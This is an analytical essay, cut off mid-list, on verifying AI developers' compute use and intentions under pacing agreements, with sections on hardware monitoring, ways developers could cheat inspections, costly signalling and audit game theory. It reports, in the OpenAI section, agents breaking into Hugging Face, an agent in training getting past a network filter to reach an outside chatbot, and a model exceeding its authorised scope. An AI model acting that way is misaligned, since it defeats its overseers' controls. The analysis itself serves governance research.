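The argument over the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how a true statement about compute can mislead. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which came to $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many readers took this as the cost of building a competitive model, while others suspected DeepSeek of hiding chips obtained in breach of US export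 controls.

Anyone can check DeepSeek's declared chip-hours for V3 against the model's size and training data. DeepSeek said that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do this in the declared chip-hours, each chip must have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, a third of its 16-bit maximum or a sixth of its 8-bit maximum. That rate is quite ordinary, so the claim is plausible. To verify it, someone would have to see the records or repeat parts of the run.

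The figure covered only that training run and, as DeepSeek stated, excluded earlier research and experiments. A rental price also doesn't show what a company spent on its own hardware. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Both numbers could be right, since a company with access to 50,000 chips can use 2,048 of them for one run.

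Even the larger number, 50,000 chips, may overstate the stock's computing power, because SemiAnalysis thought the stock included many H20s, a weaker export model with about 15% of an H100's computing speed. If 30,000 of the 50,000 were H20s, the stock would have the capacity of about 24,500 H100s.

For a rival trying to predict DeepSeek's next model, the company's stock of chips matters more than the cost of its last training run. Satellites would have revealed little about either. At 1.4 kW per chip, the V3 run needed about 3 MW, which any large office complex might use. The run also used less computation than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a rule that covered only runs above that threshold would have missed a model that startled DeepSeek's American competitors.

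Outsiders still debate AI developers' computing power mostly from statements and leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems. It also considers whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it claims. Specific remarks are more useful than vague ones, but a leak still provides only someone's account of the hardware.

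### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues ask what two states would need if each assumed that the other might cheat. They consider only uses of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Does it comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large job?
- Are there undeclared data centres?

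A cheat will go wherever it is least likely to be caught, so the whole scheme is about as strong as its weakest answer.

They propose six *layers*, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of its work | Basic features exist, but probably not securely enough; complete records and tamper-proof chips are unbuilt |
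| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Prototypes; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work; trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | Meters exist; the analysis is unfinished and the trusted computers are unbuilt |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Exist in other fields; ready to adapt |
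| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Exist in other fields; ready to adapt |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Exists; effectiveness uncertain |

The last three depend on people, and a later section covers what insiders can report. States could use these three soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group.

Chip security features could give the clearest view, because the chip itself would record the code and data it handles. But they are hard to trust, because the chip's owner controls the building that houses it and a manufacturer in a rival state may have designed it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If installed chips turn out to be insecure, they may need to be replaced, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120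 billion.

Separate devices avoid part of this problem, since states can inspect them together and attach them to existing chips. But precise measurements might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. States would also need proof that the devices couldn't be used to steal secrets.

Since the RAND paper appeared, work on these devices has moved from paper designs to hardware. The engineering company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with a system for repeating some of the computations. The startup Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. This is the builders' own account, and a few racks hold far fewer than 71,000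 chips. Still, governments would probably learn more from a published attack that succeeds than from another paper design.

### Training or serving customers?

Many possible agreements would restrict training but let developers continue to serve customers. Because the same chips can do both, a verifier would have to determine which they are being used for, a task researchers call *workload classification*. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange results. Serving uses chips less evenly because it follows customer demand. A site's power draw may therefore reveal whether it is training models or serving them.

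Workload classification works less well when a developer cheats, because the developer could serve customers in steady batches or disguise its training pattern. Much of modern training also looks like serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model spends a lot of its time producing attempts at tasks, which uses the chips in nearly the same way as answering a customer. Baker and colleagues regard workload classification as a useful supplement, but too coarse to answer any of their four questions fully.

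A more precise proposal starts with the developer's declaration. Suppose Tarn declares a training run and stores snapshots of the model along the way. The verifier picks a snapshot at random, loads it onto a trusted computer, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data, and checks whether the result roughly matches the next snapshot. If enough samples match, the declared run probably took place, although researchers still need better tests for data designed to fool the check.

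The verifier then checks whether Tarn's chips did any undeclared work. It looks for declared jobs that ran unusually slowly, power use that the declared work doesn't explain, and patterns of power use that don't fit that kind of work.

Slow work is ambiguous evidence because software varies in efficiency. Suppose well-written software would reach 50% of the chips' maximum speed, but Tarn's declared work reached only 30%. Tarn may have inefficient software, or it may have used the remaining 40% of its achievable computing for a secret run. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could help an inefficient developer improve its software, possibly with payment from the developer. They acknowledge that this would be technology transfer, and a competitor might well refuse to help Tarn use its chips more efficiently.

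### Small and undeclared sites

None of these devices helps with undeclared data centres. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%, and says that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Some larger sites are also hard to assess from outside, such as a standard Amazon data centre, which can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious external cooling fans.

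A cheat could also divide a run among many sites. If Tarn spread its 71,000 chips over ten buildings, each would need only 10 MW. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange data over slower links, but Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at it. A cheat might also build underground or underwater. Few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, so a state that hid from satellites this way might be reported by an informant at the builder.

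Counting all the chips sold would not reveal a site as small as Tarn's, which is 100 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the world's stock at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill Tarn's site twice.

A register of individual chips would do much better, because inspectors could check a random sample. Suppose states have registered 15 million chips and one state has secretly moved 75,000 of them, or 0.5%. If inspectors ask to see 600 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.995^600) of picking at least one that is missing. They would need to follow up, since one missing chip might be a clerical error. The sample would not include chips that were never registered, so states would have to register existing chips and monitor the factories, which Baker and colleagues consider challenging but perhaps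 possible.

### What compute data could verify about a slowdown

A verifier cannot tell what to measure from an agreement merely to "pace" AI development. The Institute for Progress objects that the term is vague and could cover many measures. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more specific and proposes four rules that the US government could apply to US companies.

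| Rule | What somebody must check | What compute data could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvement of frontier models, for example by reserving all compute for outside customers | That no chips train or improve models | A great deal, if all large sites are known |
| Reserve minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Each share, who the customers are, and what the research is | The total and, with good devices, rough shares |
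| Use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research | Which model did which task | With good devices, which model ran |
| Keep risk below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month | The risk itself | Very little |

A pause is easiest to verify if it means switching the chips off. An idle data centre uses little electricity and gives off little heat, which infrared images may reveal. The AI Futures Project thinks countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips if they agreed to pause without preparing other checks. If the chips go on serving customers, the site looks as busy as before, and the verifier must rely on workload classification. No device would detect staff who worked out better algorithms on paper during the pause.

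Minimum shares require more precise monitoring than they seem to. The 70% and 25% shares leave Tarn 5% of its compute, or about 3,600 of its 71,000 chips, for developing stronger models. If Tarn secretly moved another five percentage points from customers to development, it would double the compute for that work. Baker and colleagues think that separate monitoring devices suit agreements in which a fairly small undeclared fraction is not a major concern, but under this rule it would be. Even the permitted 5% would allow about 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and more as Tarn bought chips.

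Even exact shares would not reveal whether an outside customer was generating training data and selling it back to Tarn, or whether Tarn was training on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both, but enforcing the ban would require access to contracts and training data. The group also doubts that regulators could reliably separate safety research from research that makes models stronger. It would instead make Tarn publish the research, so that any discoveries would help its rivals too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists published research and the classification of compute as evidence that a regulator would need for this rule.

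Enforcing the age limit on models requires checking which model is running rather than how much computing power is used. Amodo hopes to prove that specific chips are running a specific approved model. That would help, but an engineer can use the same model to write a web page or to improve a training program, and the chips do similar work in both cases. Auditors would have to read enough of the work to decide which tasks counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could do this after some trial and error.

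The paper predicts that government penalties and auditors with extensive access will be enough for these rules inside the United States, and it treats hardware devices as an extra. For an agreement with China, it calls for stronger devices, such as network taps, and some way to deal with "dark compute", meaning chips outside the agreement that nobody monitors.

The risk ceiling depends least on compute. A monitor could confirm how many chips Tarn gives to safety research, but not how much safer the research makes its models. Gan calculates how much this matters in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measured risks. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. If all compute went to safety research, closing that gap would take about 17 months at Gan's fitted rate of progress. At 57% of that rate, it would take about 30 months,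 the longest the scenario allows for development, and compute records would look the same in both cases.

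## Can a developer's intentions be verified?

Even a rival that could account for all of Tarn's chips would not know when Tarn intended to use them again to develop a stronger model. International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether states can learn each other's intentions. Some think they can't, because intentions exist only in the minds of a few people, while others think certain actions reveal them. The second view is more useful for judging AI developers, but by its standards, most of what developers have done to show restraint is weak evidence of their intentions.

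### The case against reading intentions

Mearsheimer (2010), in *The Gathering Storm*, argues that states can see and count each other's weapons but cannot verify each other's intentions. Leaders sometimes lie about their plans, and nobody knows who will run a country's foreign policy in ten years. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union was bent on dominating Eurasia. Mearsheimer also thought that China in 2010 was too weak to pick a fight with the United States, so its restraint revealed little about what it would do once stronger. Similarly, a developer that trails the leader may call for a slower pace because it believes in slowing down or because it wants time to catch up.

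Rosato (2014) reaches the same conclusion in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* and gives his reasons in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force. Aggressive states want to look peaceful, and peaceful states may want to look tough to deter attackers. Joining an international institution that can't punish members for breaking its rules proves little, an objection that applies equally to the voluntary White House Accord. Even a correct reading of a state's intentions can go out of date when its leaders or circumstances change.

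Mearsheimer's contrast between visible weapons and invisible plans is weaker for AI, because outsiders can't count algorithms or unreleased models either. But a developer's intentions may be easier to infer than a foreign ministry's, because its employees change jobs, it signs contracts with other companies, and courts can demand its documents. Rosato shows that a state can't be *confident* of another's intentions, but a company deciding whether to delay a training run by three months doesn't need confidence. It would help a great deal to know whether the chance of a rival cheating is nearer 10% or 60%.

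### Acts that only some developers would choose

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied directly to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) sets out the theory behind much of this side of the debate. States with good or bad intentions could both take an action that requires no sacrifice, so observers learn nothing from it. Observers should look for actions that use up resources the state can't recover, or that severely limit what it can do later.

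Suppose Tarn offers to leave a fifth of its chips idle for six months to persuade a competitor, Holm, to slow down. If Tarn sincerely wants a slower pace, the idle chips cost it $1 billion in lost business. If it secretly wants to win the race, they cost it $4 billion, because it also loses ground. Either way, Tarn gains $2 billion if Holm believes the offer is sincere. Only a sincere Tarn would come out ahead, so Holm can believe the offer. If the idle chips cost only $100 million in both cases, a racing Tarn would make the offer too. If they cost even a sincere Tarn $3 billion, Tarn wouldn't make the offer in either case. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model of mistrust in laboratory experiments, describe the same narrow range, in which a signal is costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk.

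Some evidence is useful because nobody produced it to persuade anyone. The political scientist Robert Jervis called such evidence an *index*, meaning something closely tied to an actor's aims and hard for the actor to manipulate. Tarn's private electricity orders for 2028 would be an index of how much computing it expects to do, because it orders the power it needs rather than an amount chosen to impress Holm.

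Observers may misread such evidence. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents on how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. The documents best fitted her own theory of selective attention, in which leaders sometimes ignore costly acts and rely on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings. Leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to dismiss a reassuring act as a trick, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the weapons they are used to counting. Personal impressions probably matter a lot in frontier AI too, because the industry is small and Amodei and several colleagues worked at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic.

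### Cheap talk, sunk costs and tied hands

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker can make it without giving anything up. The remarks by Amodei and Hassabis at Davos were close to cheap talk, since a chief executive who never intended to slow down could have said the same things.

Cheap talk can still carry information if the listener's reaction could hurt the speaker. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) gives the example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who privately convinced Russia that Germany would support Austria-Hungary. A state that would not fight has a reason not to bluff this way, because the other side may turn against it. For the same reason, a private warning from Tarn that it will race if Holm releases a stronger model may be more believable than a promise to slow down. The warning could make Holm speed up, which a developer hoping for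 a pause would want to avoid.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways to make a message costly. A leader can *sink costs* by using resources now, whatever happens later, as when a state mobilises troops. Or a leader can *tie hands* by arranging to suffer later for breaking a promise. A public promise does this if voters will punish a leader who breaks it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed it in the 1950s.

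*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, applies both ideas to AI. Its examples include large investments in facilities for testing models (sunk costs) and public commitments to test them (tied hands). It also uses two other types of cost distinguished in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). *Instalment costs* are incurred in the future whatever the sender does, such as the cost of continually accounting for chips in data centres. *Reducible costs* are incurred at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later by acting as it said it would.

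Anthropic initially held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. CSET treats this decision as an instalment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush. That seems fair, but some of CSET's other examples are weaker. A public commitment to test models, for example, constrains a developer only if somebody will notice a breach and punish it.

Real acts often combine the two kinds of cost, which can make bluffing worthwhile. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilising troops costs money and raises the chance of winning a war. Nobody bluffs in Fearon's models, but some states bluff in Slantchev's, which includes both effects. If Tarn spends $2 billion on chips for safety research, it has sunk the money but can use the chips to race. Holm should give more credit to a signal that leaves Tarn less able to race.

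In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find a deeper problem with sunk costs. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from reassuring its rivals, because it can exploit their trust later. If Holm's pause gave a racing Tarn the market, for example, Tarn might gain $10 billion, not $2 billion. It would then be willing to pay $4 billion to leave chips idle, so the offer would no longer prove anything about its intentions.

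Tied hands avoid this problem because they penalize only a party that breaks its promise. But the penalty must exceed the gain, so a $3 billion loss of reputation would not stop a racing Tarn from breaking its promise to gain $10 billion. Patell and Guest suggest that a state put assets in escrow and recover them only if it keeps its commitment. They concede that this is almost unprecedented, and that no deposit might be large enough if AI gave one country overwhelming power. The idea may suit companies better, because a lead of a few months over a competitor is worth a finite sum. Tarn could perhaps deposit $12 billion, which is more than it would gain by breaking its promise.

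### Anthropic's changed pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main public safety framework, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition fits Amodei's broader reasoning. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the problem by saying that a company that stops alone may fall far behind its competitors without making anyone safer.

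In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, describes Anthropic as dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. More than a year earlier, Karnofsky (2024) had offered a kinder reading of such changes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared safety commitments to early versions of a product, which companies should try out and keep revising. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. Frequent revision is a reasonable way to improve a test for dangerous capabilities, but it is a less convincing defence when the revision removes a constraint that was about to become burdensome.

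If Anthropic had always meant to race, it could have kept the pledge for its public value and found a reason to ignore it later. Instead, it dropped the pledge openly and accepted criticism that it could have postponed, which is modest evidence that it does not make promises it plans to break. The change is much stronger evidence that Anthropic would not stop alone in a close race. But a rival can learn little from it about whether Anthropic would slow down if everyone else did, because a company that would do so and a company that would never slow down both have reason to drop an unconditional promise.

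The old pledge also constrained Anthropic only weakly, since the company could remove it by publishing a new version. The new condition is harder for outsiders to apply, because they would first have to establish how large Anthropic's lead was.

### Withheld models and paused training

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. It gave the model to roughly 50 vetted cybersecurity partners, according to The Next Web. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos and restricted access so that defenders would have a head start before less responsible developers had similar models. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards.

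Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back a publicity routine. He compares it to OpenAI's 2019 announcement that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, a decision several of Anthropic's founders took part in. A company that wanted attention might well have done the same. But Anthropic probably also lost two months of general sales, which a company interested only in money would have been reluctant to give up. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily developers can fake a signal and how its meaning changes once they have an incentive to send it. If calling a model dangerous reliably brings headlines, each further announcement is weaker evidence of caution. Anthropic would show its intentions more clearly if it held a model back while a competitor was selling one just as good.

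OpenAI stopped work more than once after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and according to its post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned run until August 28. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

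The August pause is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down for the sake of an agreement. A developer determined to win would also have stopped to work out why its agents had compromised its own systems. OpenAI was also able to start rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after the hold on its largest run ended.

The September pause is better evidence. It covered more work and had no end date, while competitors could continue. A developer that cared only about speed would probably have fixed the filter and restarted as much as it could. But the public learned about the pause from OpenAI, whose wording leaves some doubt about whether it covered training without tools. Political pressure may also have contributed, because the Senate had already begun investigating the Hugging Face attack.

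OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that it intends to slow down than it seems. A model that exceeds its authority is a bad product, so a company with no interest in slowing down could also have held it back. Customers would lose access, but OpenAI's researchers could still use the model to build its successor. A rival would learn more from finding out whether they did, because a company that was racing would badly want to keep using the model internally.

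All three decisions followed problems with OpenAI's own models. They are some evidence that OpenAI will stop when its systems misbehave, but they don't show that it would stop because Anthropic or Google had agreed to stop.

### Which evidence is worth most

The evidence that best shows what a developer plans today does not always best predict what it will do later, when a competitor pulls ahead or money runs short. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence for each purpose, with 1 the strongest.

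| Evidence | Present plan | Later choice under pressure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | 3 | 1 | The penalty may be smaller than the gain from breaking them |
| Allocation of compute and staff | 1 | 3 | The developer may reverse it quickly or mislabel the work |
| Internal decision records | 2 | 2 | Staff may write them for the auditor |
| Insider testimony | 4 | 4 | The insider may be mistaken, resentful or far from the decision |
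| Public statements | 5 | 5 | A developer with the opposite plan could say the same thing |

A commitment is binding if breaking it is expensive or impossible. Suppose Tarn leases 40,000 of its 71,000 chips to a hospital network for two years and must pay $3 billion if it takes them back early. The contract gives Tarn a reason to leave the chips with the hospitals even after its management changes, though it doesn't prove that Tarn supports pacing. A promise in a policy document wouldn't give Tarn that reason, because Tarn could rewrite the document next month.

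A developer's allocation of compute and staff is the best evidence of its current intentions because it is expensive to fake. If Tarn claims to be pacing but 450 of its 500 researchers are training a larger model, the claim is probably false. If it has moved 300 of them to safety work, the claim is more believable, though Tarn could move them back within a week. Leasing out chips or disbanding a team would take longer to reverse, so those steps are better evidence of what Tarn will do next year.

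Decision records can show why a developer did something as well as what it did. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record each consequential decision before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. They argue that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. A rival should look especially for a decision to hold back that cost the developer money while a competitor was ahead. Records written before anyone expected an inspection deserve the most trust, because nobody had a reason to write them for the inspector.

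Insiders can reveal plans that never reach the official record. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up money, which makes his warning hard to dismiss as insincere. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed, but he put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Their statements are good evidence of what well-placed researchers believe about the danger, but much weaker evidence of what Anthropic's board would do if OpenAI stopped, because neither man was describing such a decision.

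The law gives little protection to an employee who reveals a plan to race. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people with authority inside the company. They don't cover a warning to a competitor or a foreign government that Tarn is about to break a pacing agreement. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may also have made other employees more cautious. Rivals that want to rely on insiders would therefore have to write a protected channel for such warnings into their agreement.

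Several weak clues can sometimes add up to strong evidence, an argument Rosato considers in a later book chapter, *Against Optimism*. Combining clues works best when they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Tarn's board minutes, staffing figures and press releases all come from the same management, so a former employee's account and a power meter that Holm helped install would add more than another document from Tarn.

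### A plan today and a choice tomorrow

An auditor who examined Anthropic's policy in January 2026 could have correctly confirmed that it promised a pause if safeguards were inadequate, but that finding would have been out of date by the end of February. An auditor who had also read drafts of the next version might have seen the change coming, so access to plans still under discussion is more useful than access to the current policy.

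Patell and Guest give two reasons why a sincere plan may not last. In the *type shift* problem, the people in charge change, or the same people change their minds. In the *power shift* problem, the rewards change. For example, Tarn may honestly plan in January to hold back until June, then in April discover an algorithm that would give it a year's lead. Its conduct before then was a response to a much smaller temptation. Continuing diplomacy does little about power shift, but Patell and Guest think it can help with type shift, because each new contact gives rivals a chance to notice a change of aims.

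Predicting the later choice also requires knowing why a developer is racing now. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but military pressure can make an insecure one more frightened and more dangerous. A developer that races to dominate the market may buy the same chips and hire the same people as one that races because it fears its rivals. The fearful developer might slow down if it could see that its rivals had slowed down, which is how Amodei described Anthropic at Davos. To predict Tarn's choice, Holm therefore has to consider both Tarn's character and what Tarn will be able to verify about Holm.

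### Whose intentions matter?

CSET warns that an AI company's motives may differ from those of the state where it is based. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had applied that label to an American company. The refusal is one of the most convincing costly signals a developer has sent, because a company that didn't mind those uses would have had little reason to refuse. But it concerned military use, not the pace of research, and it didn't show what the Pentagon would do with another company's model. *Three labs with a plan and a memorandum* describes a presidential memorandum that calls for faster use of AI in intelligence and warfare, with technology from several suppliers.

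A government can also make a company appear more or less cautious than it is. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. A foreign observer who saw only that the models had disappeared could have mistaken a government order for voluntary restraint. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a June 2 executive order that set up federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release, so some future delays may reflect the government's timetable rather than the developer's caution.

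Beijing may not separate an American developer's intentions from Washington's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials think the same way about Anthropic, they will want to know what Washington would allow or order it to do, even if they trust its managers.

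Investors and suppliers also limit a company's choices. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. Anthropic is also preparing to list its shares publicly. The compute agreements are themselves costly signals that the company intends to move quickly. Even if its managers sincerely wanted to slow down, they would still have to pay for the computing power or find somebody else to take it. To predict whether Anthropic would keep a promise to pause, an auditor would need to know how much of that spending it could cancel, and at what cost.

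## When does a verified finding change what rivals are expected to do?

A competitor can learn something true about an AI developer without changing its own plans. Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer, Tarn, has kept its promise to hold back. Tarn's competitor, Holm, might go on racing because Tarn could too easily have fooled the auditor, or because racing is Holm's better option whatever Tarn does. A simple game with invented numbers separates these two cases.

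### A race in four numbers

Tarn and Holm each decide once, at the same time, whether to race or hold back. The table gives Holm's payoffs, and Tarn's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Tarn holds back | Tarn races |
|---|---|---|
| Holm holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Holm races | 3.5 | 2 |

Holm does best when both companies hold back, perhaps because a slower pace is safer and both still earn money. It does worst if it holds back alone.

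Let p be the chance that Tarn holds back. On average, Holm earns 4p by holding back and 3.5p + 2(1 − p) by racing, so holding back is at least as good for Holm once p reaches 0.8. If Holm puts p at 0.5, an observer should predict that Holm will race, even though Holm would prefer that both companies held back.

Economists call this an *assurance game*. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both companies hold back and one in which both race, because neither gains by switching alone. Holm's choice depends on what it believes about Tarn, so evidence about Tarn can change that choice.

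### What an audit does to a belief

Holm starts with a belief of 0.5 that Tarn is holding back. Suppose an auditor then inspects Tarn with a test that passes 95% of developers that are holding back and 40% of cheats. Out of 1,000 developers, half of them cheats, 475 honest ones and 200 cheats would pass. About 70% of those that pass are honest, so a pass raises Holm's belief to 0.70. Holm still races because that is below the 0.8 it needs to hold back.

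If only 5% of cheats pass, there are 475 honest passes and 25 dishonest ones. Holm's belief that a pass is honest rises to 0.95, and the observer should now predict that Holm will hold back.

How much a pass changes Holm's belief depends on the ratio of the honest developers' pass rate to the cheats' pass rate. Starting from a belief of 0.5, Holm needs a ratio of at least 4, so no more than about 24% of cheats can pass. Passing more honest developers in the lenient audit hardly helps. Even if it passed all of them, Holm's belief would only reach 0.71.

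The result also depends on where Holm starts. In the next table, the lenient audit passes 40% of cheats and the strict audit passes 5%.

| Holm's starting belief | Lenient audit: pass | Lenient audit: fail | Strict audit: pass | Strict audit: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
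| 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

If Holm's initial trust in Tarn is only 0.10, Holm races even after Tarn passes the strict audit. At 0.50, Holm races whatever the result of the lenient audit. At 0.65, a pass on the lenient audit is enough to make Holm hold back. At 0.85, Holm already plans to hold back, so only a failed audit would change its decision.

The same audit might still matter for another decision. In a model that Patell and Guest adapt from earlier work on signalling, a state must decide whether to start a preventive conflict before a rival gains a decisive advantage from AI, without knowing whether the rival is restrained or aggressive. If the state would attack once it put the probability that the rival is restrained below 0.10, a failed lenient audit could start a war, even though neither audit result would have changed the state's decision to race.

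All of this assumes that Holm knows how often cheaters pass. The obvious way to measure that is to pay a skilled team to cheat and count how often it succeeds, as the testers of Lucid Computing's monitoring equipment do on a small scale. Without this measurement, Holm has to guess whether a clean report is closer to the lenient case or the strict one. A costly signal raises the same question, because it is convincing only if few cheaters would send it.

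### When racing pays even against a restrained rival

If the reward for racing alone rises from 3.5 to 5, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which Holm earns more by racing whatever Tarn does. If Tarn holds back, Holm earns 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If Tarn races, Holm earns 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. In a single play, even a perfect audit of Tarn's intentions can't make Holm hold back. A finding that Tarn plans to hold back would only confirm that Holm can earn 5 by racing.

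Holm will hold back only if racing alone becomes less profitable. Suppose Tarn would detect Holm's breach half the time, early enough to resume racing. Holm would then earn either 5 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 3.5, which restores the assurance game. If Holm can detect and answer Tarn's breaches equally well, holding back also becomes less risky for Holm, because it would earn an average of 1 instead of 0 if Tarn cheats. The belief Holm needs falls from 0.8 to about 0.67, so the lenient audit's 0.70 is now enough.

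Whether an audit is useful to a rival can therefore depend more on the rival's ability to respond than on the audit's quality. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that monitoring with a timely response can support restraint between two countries but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing remains a stable outcome too.

Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the international race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, because defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. It concludes that a race would be so dangerous that states could cooperate even if verification were far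 from perfect.

The game suggests that this is mostly a disagreement about danger. If we subtract 2 from every outcome of the prisoner's dilemma above in which anybody races, to allow for the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, racing alone yields 3, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. The dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which Holm needs a belief of at least 0.67 that its rival will show restraint before it does the same. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly frames the choice as whether a better chance of winning outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about whether and when superintelligence can be built.

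If that is right, the most useful finding for Holm might be about its own models. A report that convinced Holm's board that its next system was likely to escape control could change Holm's choice, even if no audit of Tarn would.

### Conditions for a changed prediction

For a finding about Tarn to change the prediction about Holm, four things must be true:

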